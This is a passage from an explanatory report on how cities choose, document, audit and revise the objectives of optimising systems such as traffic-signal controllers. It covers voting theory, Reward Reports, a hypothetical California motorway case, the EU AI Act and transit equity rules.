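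An operator therefore cannot treat the result of a vote as simply what the public wants, because the result also depends on the voting rule and often on who drew up the list of plans. Arrow's theorem does not justify letting a developer decide alone, since that would make the developer the dictator that Arrow's conditions rule out. The theorem also applies only to rankings, which can show that pedestrians prefer plan C to plan A but not that plan C saves them 45 seconds. Adding up measured waits uses that information, so the theorem does not apply, but someone then has to judge that a second matters equally to everyone.

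The problem can also disappear when the options lie along a single line, as Houston's possible budget splits did. Suppose three board members want to spend 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the budget on ridership, and each likes a share less the further it is from her favourite. Then 70 per cent beats any other share in a majority vote.

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a related result about strategic voting, which means voting against one's real preferences to get a better outcome. If a vote can have three or more outcomes and no single person controls it, voting honestly cannot always be the best tactic for everyone. In the original Borda count at the junction, pedestrians and side-street drivers like plan C best and plan A least. If they all rank plan B first instead, it gets 1,900 points and beats plan A. Main-road drivers could respond by ranking plan B last, and plan A would win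 again.

The theorem does not show how often such tactics would work, and they usually require a good guess about other people's votes. Lee and colleagues think it would be virtually impossible to manipulate their food algorithm, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too confident, because a pantry in a very poor district would benefit in almost every decision from exaggerating the importance of poverty, without having to predict any of them.

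Korecki and colleagues argue that Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply to their junction because the ballot has only two goals. That is right for majority voting, but proportional voting can produce many mixtures of the two. A driver who wants an even mixture and expects most others to vote for fewer stops does best to vote for shorter waits, even if she would pick fewer stops when choosing between the two goals on her own.

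Some rules are harder to manipulate than others. If Houston's three imaginary board members took the average of their preferred shares, the one who wanted 80 per cent could claim to want 100 and raise the result from 70 to 77. If they took the middle figure instead, her exaggeration would not change the result.

### Small groups with a lot to lose

A vote can produce a bad result even when everyone votes honestly. Compared with plan B, plan A saves each main-road driver 10 seconds but delays each bus passenger by 40 seconds and each pedestrian and side-street driver by 20. Main-road drivers make up 64 per cent of the people at the junction, so plan A wins a simple majority.

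The council could give extra votes to people with more at stake. If everyone except the main-road drivers had two votes, plan B would beat plan A by 1,000 to 900. With one and a half votes each, plan B would lose, so the council would have to defend the exact number it chose.

A protected minimum is easier to defend. If the council first rules that no group may wait more than 70 seconds on average, plan A is excluded, and plan B beats plan C by 1,100 votes to 300. The protection works only if the majority cannot change the limit, because raising it to 80 seconds would let plan A back in. The council should set the limit before anyone knows which plans it would exclude. It should also check that at least one plan can meet the limit, since no plan found in most meetings on AGORA's larger network did.

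### Trying a plan before voting on it

People may also support a plan they would reject if they knew how it would affect them, as happened in Boston. Houston's map exercise and the sample decisions in the food study made the consequences easier to see, but only for the people who took part.

With traffic signals, an operator can run each plan for two weeks and then hold the vote. Pedestrians would know what an 80-second wait feels like, and the engineers could restore the old timings at any time. The operator should still publish the waits for every group, because a driver who likes plan A won't notice how long bus passengers wait under it.

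A short trial can also mislead voters. Two months after Houston launched its new network, total bus ridership was somewhat lower than a year earlier, according to Streetsblog USA's *How Is Houston's Big Bus Network Redesign Working Out?* (2015). Walker considered this normal after such a large change. If residents had voted then, they would have judged the network before passengers had adapted to it. A metro line cannot be trialled, so voters have to rely on forecasts.

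### Many values, one signal plan

All these procedures combine people's views into a single decision, and averaging them too early can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose half the residents think a second of a pedestrian's time should count the same as anyone else's, and the other half think it should count seven times as much. The average weight is four, which is midway between the two views but selects plan C, exactly the plan the second half wanted, and makes no concession to the first half.

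*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Montréal, proposes pluralistic alignment, in which a city would collect people's conflicting values and keep them separate instead of reducing them to a single target. The city would then openly negotiate which standards to build into its software and streets.

Part of the case for this comes from studies in which Montréal residents rated pictures of streets. They agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement.

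Mushkani also used residents' preferences to adjust a program that generates images of public spaces, and asked residents to compare its pictures with those from the original program. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the adjusted program, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Leaving out the neutral answers puts support for the adjusted program at 70 per cent, but only a third of all judgments favoured it. Mushkani argues that a city should treat so much neutrality as a matter for public discussion, whereas the traffic system that Zhao and colleagues built discarded comparisons for which its language model's answers were uncertain. Some neutral answers may only mean that two pictures looked equally good, so the city would have to ask people what they meant.

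The obvious objection is that a junction can run only one signal plan at a time. It could alternate between plans that different groups prefer, but this may serve almost everybody badly. Compared with plan B, running plan A for half of each hour and plan C for the other half would make drivers on both roads and bus passengers wait longer and save pedestrians only 2.5 seconds. Changing plans by time of day makes more sense where needs change too, for example if plan C runs when pupils are walking to school.

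Pluralistic alignment therefore cannot replace a final choice, and Mushkani's version provides for one by ending in negotiated standards. It can still improve the choice by showing the council how each group fares under each plan, much as a Pareto set does, before anyone combines the results. If the council then chose plan B, pedestrians would still have to wait 60 seconds, but the council could record their objection so that nobody could later cite an average as proof that they had agreed.

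## Recording, auditing and revising the objective

Suppose the council chooses plan B for the invented junction and rules that no group may wait more than 70 seconds on average. Five years later, a new engineer finds the number 70 in the software. If she can't tell whether the council voted for it or a contractor copied it from another city, she doesn't know whether she may change it.

### What a Reward Report contains

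Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard document for this kind of information, which the operator or developer keeps up to date for as long as the system runs. It has six parts:

| Part | Contents | Possible entry for the junction |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates of the current objective | The council's traffic department, from March |
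| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, known failures | Minimise person delay; also watch the longest pedestrian wait |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake, and how they can object | The bus company and the school; complaints go to the council |
| Implementation | The formula, its scaling, the sensors, and what lies outside the model | The signals one street back are outside |
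| Evaluation | Tests, and the standards the system must meet | Waits for all four groups under each plan |
| Maintenance | Dates and triggers for review, and a log of changes | Every year, or when any group's wait passes 70 seconds |

The measures to monitor, which Gilbert and colleagues call oversight metrics, are deliberately left out of the reward. Because training does not push the controller to game them, they can show that the service is getting worse even when the controller earns a high reward.

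Developers already use two similar documents. A datasheet describes a dataset and how it was collected. A model card describes a trained model, with its recommended uses and measured performance. For the junction, a datasheet could record that wire loops counted the cars, and a model card could record how long drivers waited in tests. Neither has to explain why the system minimises delay or who decided that it should. Gilbert and colleagues see the change log as the main difference from other documents, because it shows how the objective and people's assumptions about it have developed.

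In an earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues also wanted designers to record the measures they had considered and rejected, so that people harmed by the system could use the document as a "design receipt". This record could be the most useful part of the document. If a developer rejected person delay because nobody knew how full the buses were, a resident could ask whether the bus company's new ticket machines now provide that information. The later template has no heading for rejected objectives. It comes closest under evaluation, where developers may compare how the system would behave under other specifications.

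Gilbert and colleagues expect the reports to be most useful for systems that learn from data and act automatically, and they mention that school bus scheduling often isn't data-driven. This scope seems too narrow, because Boston's timetable used conventional optimisation and its families would still have benefited from a public record of the weights.

### A motorway exit in California

To show how such a report might develop, Gilbert and colleagues invent a system for an exit from State Route 24, near Oakland. The state transport department, Caltrans, sends speed and lane recommendations to self-driving cars, which smooth the traffic around them and so reduce stop-and-go waves. With speeds in metres per second, the reward at each step is

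25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (h₁ + h₂ + …)

Here v is the speed of the traffic, and each h is the number of seconds by which a controlled car's gap to the car in front falls short of one second. The first term is a fixed reward for every step without a crash, since a crash ends the simulation and forfeits all later rewards. The second term penalises any departure from 25 metres per second, and the third penalises driving too close. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two of the controlled cars are half a second behind the cars in front, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 = 19.9. A controlled car that leaves almost no gap reduces the reward by only about 0.1, the same as slowing the traffic by a tenth of a metre per second.

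The formula does not distinguish between kinds of vehicle, and it leaves out the streets beyond the exit. The imaginary log shows what follows:

| Date in 2021 | What officials learn | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| January | The system is ready for real traffic | Caltrans, Oakland and Berkeley agree to meet, and to retrain it, every six weeks |
| February | It performs worse than in simulation | They lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain |
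| April | It holds back diesel vehicles near the exit | They start measuring diesel traffic separately |
| May | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit | Nothing |
| June | Residents near Emeryville complain of diesel vehicles, noise and dirtier air | They set up a taskforce to recommend changes |

The log helped in June, because officials could trace the complaints back to the behaviour they had noted in April, but it did not make them act sooner. In April they left the reward alone because accidents and drivers' complaints had not increased, though neither figure would show lorries taking a different route. In May they saw that diesel vehicles had stopped using the exit but apparently did not ask where those vehicles had gone. Emeryville was not a party to the agreement, so its residents had to complain to the public works departments of two other cities.

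The three terms of the formula never change. In June, the officials consider banning diesel vehicles from Emeryville's residential streets and retraining the controller to handle them properly, but neither remedy would add the residents' interests to the reward.

A written record also lets outsiders catch mistakes. The imaginary report lists 1,800 steps for a one-hour simulation with 0.2-second steps, but the correct number is 18,000. The mistake could be only in the text or also in the software, and a reader who spots it knows to ask which.

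No transport or electricity operator appears to have adopted Reward Reports. The other examples that Gilbert and colleagues published cover a chatbot, a film recommender and a game-playing program. They wrote these themselves, with help from Meta's developers on the chatbot report. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course*, writes that companies with influential systems are largely unregulated, so the burden of documentation falls on the public. Volunteers can describe a film website from published papers, but they can hardly work out the weights used to control a city's traffic lights.

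*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a similar document that records every part of the reward, its scale, the constraints and the people who helped select them. It also requires testing how the results change with different values for the important weights or the planning horizon. At the junction, this test would show the council which changes to the pedestrian weight make no difference.

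### What an audit should measure

The people who run the system write its Reward Report, and somebody else has to compare the report with what happens on the street. Suppose a junction runs plan B until the council buys a system that minimises vehicle delay and therefore switches to plan A. The supplier can truthfully announce that vehicle delay fell by 31 per cent. An auditor who also measures outcomes outside the objective will find that person delay rose by 13 per cent and that bus passengers now wait three times as long. The auditor should publish the list of measures before the results come in, because otherwise the council or the supplier can pick whichever ones improved.

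The auditor also needs results broken down by neighbourhood and type of traveller together. An average pedestrian wait of 40 seconds across ten districts could mean 30 seconds in eight of them and 80 in the other two. Averages for very small groups are unreliable and could reveal one person's movements. If only three wheelchair users cross in a week, it would be better to talk to them.

A fair comparison with the old system has to account for other changes over the same period. Suppose the average wait falls from 40 seconds to 34 at junctions with the new signals, but also falls from 40 to 37 at similar junctions with the old ones, perhaps because schools have closed for the summer. The new signals then probably account for only three of the six seconds. The old system should also have up-to-date timings. With traffic signals, engineers can get better evidence by switching between the two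 systems week by week in random order. Weekly switching can't measure slow reactions, such as people giving up walking, which need a longer study.

Before the new system controls anything, the operator can run it on live sensor data and record what it would have done. This exposes faulty sensors and strange decisions at no risk to the public, but it can't show how traffic would respond, so the next step is a trial at a few junctions. Between audits, a detector can compare the new controller's actions with those of a trusted controller and flag possible problems, though such detectors were unreliable on the simulated motorway.

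Even a good trial may miss rare conditions, which can matter most in electricity. Gilbert and colleagues describe the South Australian blackout of 2016, when extreme weather and falling wind farm output cut the state's supply. The system automatically tried to draw more power from neighbouring Victoria, which overloaded the connection between them, and the whole South Australian grid failed. Some companies in the electricity market had also not behaved as the system's designers assumed. A month-long trial in ordinary weather would have revealed none of this, so an audit should include simulated emergencies.

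The operator also needs a way to reverse a change. For traffic signals, this can be as simple as keeping the old timings installed, naming the person who may restore them, and setting a trigger in advance, such as any group's average wait staying above 70 seconds for three days. Other services are harder to restore. Louisville could not simply return to its old bus routes because it no longer had enough drivers to run them, and it commissioned its audit only after the new routes had failed. If a change cannot be reversed, the operator should do more of the checking before making it.

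### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, these include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Bus timetables and school start times are not on the list. Guidelines from 2025 also exclude some traditional mathematical optimisation from the definition of AI, so software like Boston's may fall outside the Act.

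In July 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in the Digital Omnibus amendments. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience has no safety function. Most of the signal controllers in the research literature seem to be of this second kind.

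The amended definition of a safety component, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still covers components whose failure would endanger people. A controller that can shorten pedestrians' crossing time might therefore qualify, but one that only chooses among timings that a separate device has checked probably would not.

Marketing could affect a system's legal category, because the provider's intention matters and, under the Act, is judged partly from sales material. If a company sold crowd-detecting cameras in Europe to prevent injuries, they could be a safety component, but they might not be if it sold them to shorten waits. The slogan for the crossing in Manly, "Wait less, walk safer", covers both purposes.

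The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendments became law. The final version should appear by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), operators have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the duties for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, which were originally due on 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

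For a high-risk system, the law requires part of what a Reward Report would contain. The provider must state in its technical documents what the system optimises for, and must consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety. But the documents are for regulators, and the 2024 Act exempts critical infrastructure from three duties that would help outsiders. Public bodies that use most other listed high-risk systems must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. People seriously affected by such systems can ask for an explanation of the decision. Providers must also register most such systems in an EU database, whereas they register infrastructure systems only at national level.

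The Act therefore mainly deals with unsafe systems. A controller that adds 20 seconds to every pedestrian's wait to save each main-road driver 10 may be unfair, but it has not malfunctioned. Long waits could be considered dangerous because people give up and cross on red, but the Act would still address the risk of injury and not how the junction shares out time. Other laws, especially those against discrimination, may apply if the longer waits fall mostly on a protected group.

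### A public register and an equity test

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public register of algorithms that significantly influence official decisions or deal directly with the public. Central government departments have had to use it since 2024 under government policy, though no act of Parliament requires it. A department publishes each tool's owner, supplier and purpose, the alternatives considered, and how people can appeal. The form doesn't require the weights in a tool's objective. The register is only recommended for local councils, which run most of England's traffic lights.

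Under US federal guidance from 2012, a transit agency with at least 50 vehicles in peak service, in an urban area of 200,000 people or more, must analyse the effects of major service changes before adopting them. If a change would harm minority passengers disproportionately, the agency may go ahead only if it has a substantial legitimate reason and cannot achieve the same aim in a less discriminatory way.

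Suppose 60 per cent of passengers on the routes facing cuts belong to minorities, compared with 45 per cent across the network. An agency must justify the cuts if its threshold for a disproportionate effect is 10 percentage points, but not if it is 20. Each agency sets its own threshold after consulting the public, so the equity test contains a value judgement much like those in an objective.

The duty has also become much weaker in practice. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that are neutral on paper but have unequal effects. In December the Justice Department removed such rules from its own regulations under the Civil Rights Act. The transit duty rests on the Department of Transportation's rules, so this change did not repeal it, but it left the duty's future uncertain. Passengers can't easily enforce the duty themselves,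 because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals may not sue to enforce rules of this kind.

The British register and the American analysis would work better together, although neither covers the traffic signals at a typical junction. A resident could find an algorithm in the register and still not learn whether its results were fair. The American analysis can show that a bus plan is unfair, but it may not trace the unfairness to a weight in the software.

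### Who owns the objective

A city can use its contract to get much of what the law doesn't require. The contract should state that the city owns the objective, including its weights and limits, and may take it to another supplier. It should also give the city the system's logs, because an auditor has little to examine without them.

The rules for changing a weight should depend on the change's effect, not its size. Raising the pedestrian weight at the junction from 1 to 3 leaves plan B in place. Raising it from 3 to 3.5 switches the junction to plan C, and main-road drivers then wait 35 seconds instead of 20. An engineer could reasonably make the first change alone, but the second should go to the council. A supplier's software update can also alter people's waits without changing any weight, so the contract should require notice and a new test before an update goes live.

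Suppliers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A company may have spent years on its search method, and a competitor could copy it from a published description. Operators worry about security, because someone who knows exactly how the detectors communicate could send false signals and get a green light. They may also expect complaints about the numbers they publish.

These reasons mostly apply to the software and the equipment. A city can announce that a second of waiting counts the same for a pedestrian as for a driver, and that no group may wait more than 70 seconds on average, without revealing how the software finds a plan. If a supplier says that even the weights are secret, the city should question the purchase, because the weights determine which residents wait. With a learned controller, the weights don't fully determine the behaviour, so the city should also publish the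 measured waits for each group. An independent auditor can inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

The "design receipts" that Gilbert and colleagues hope communities will use in court create a more difficult problem. A developer who expects a lawyer to read the list of rejected objectives has a reason to leave out the embarrassing ones, or to write the list after the decision. Protecting honest entries from use in lawsuits would encourage candour, but it would also make the receipts much less useful to the people harmed. A city could partly avoid the problem by requiring suppliers to include the list in their bids, before it chooses an objective.

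### How often to revise

Frequent review sounds responsible, and the officials in the motorway example retrain their system every six weeks. But it takes time to find out whether a system works. Suppose a junction's average wait varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, because of weather, roadworks and holidays. After n weeks under each of two controllers, the standard error of the difference between them is

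4 × √(2/n)

With six weeks of each, a difference would have to be at least about 4.6 seconds, or twice the standard error, to stand out clearly from chance. Detecting a difference of 2 seconds would take 32 weeks of each, or 64 weeks in all. A system retrained every six weeks would go through about ten versions in that time, so the result would not describe any single version.

Revising the objective also disrupts people who have arranged their days around the service. Each review gives well-organised groups another chance to get the weights changed in their favour, while people who can't attend meetings every few weeks lose influence. But a service that nobody reviews can end up with priorities that no longer suit the city, as Boston's old school timetable did.

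It helps to handle mistakes separately from changes of priority. If the green signal is too short for a slow walker to cross, the engineer should correct it the same day. A proposal to give pedestrians' time double weight can wait for the yearly review, when the council can review a full year of results for every group before voting.
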